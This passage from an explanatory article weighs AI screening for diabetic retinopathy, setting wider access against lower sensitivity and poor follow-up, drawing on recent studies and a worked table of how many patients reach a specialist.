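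A more recent Johns Hopkins study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), included 3,745 adults referred to the health system's eye institute by either a primary care provider or the software. The software programme was associated with higher attendance, particularly among African American patients, according to The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access*. The study was not a randomised trial, and patients who have just had a positive test have a stronger reason to attend than those with a routine referral.

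*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a planned trial that will randomise 2,364 people and count how many of those with true referable DR attend the eye clinic. This is a better measure of success because it excludes people who attend after a false positive result.

### Can wider access make up for lower accuracy?

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a less sensitive system can do more good if many more people use it. Their formula stops when the software flags the disease. Critics can fairly reply that a flag saves nobody's sight, so the calculation should continue to the specialist's door:

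share of cases reaching a specialist = share screened × sensitivity × share of flagged patients who attend

The table applies this to 100 people with referable disease, using the attendance rates from ACCESS and assuming that everyone screened gets a result. The last row instead uses 30%, the top of the 5% to 30% range that Wolf and colleagues cite for follow-up after remote screening.

| Arrangement | Screened | Sensitivity | Attend after a positive result | Reach a specialist |
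|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral without a test | – | – | – | 22 |
| Software | 100 | 87% | 64% | 56 |
| Software, seven points less sensitive | 100 | 80% | 64% | 51 |
| Software, seven points less sensitive, poor follow-up | 100 | 80% | 30% | 24 |

On these numbers, the case for access is strong. In a group for whom the software is seven points less sensitive, about five fewer patients in 100 reach a specialist than in other groups, but more than twice as many do as under ordinary referral. The critics are also right about follow-up, because almost the whole advantage disappears if only 30% of flagged patients attend. A clinic would gain more from booking appointments and arranging transport than from raising sensitivity by a few points.

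But if 60 of the 100 would have gone to an eye doctor anyway, replacing that visit with the software would reduce the number who reach a specialist, even with the better sensitivity and 64% follow-up. Clinics should therefore offer the software to people who miss their eye examinations, and shouldn't use it to discourage those who already go.

A health service that can choose between products can ask for both wider access and equal accuracy. In London, EyeArt was about as sensitive in Black patients as in White patients, while DRISTi was seven percentage points less sensitive in Black patients.

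AI screening is likely to have a modest effect on sight. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, a simulation summarised on the website of LumineticsCore's manufacturer, estimates that 1,535 of every 100,000 people would lose vision within five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with examinations by eye care providers, a difference of about one person for every 1,100 screened. ACCESS, RAIDERS and the Johns Hopkins studies counted examinations and appointments, so they can't confirm that figure or show which groups would benefit most.
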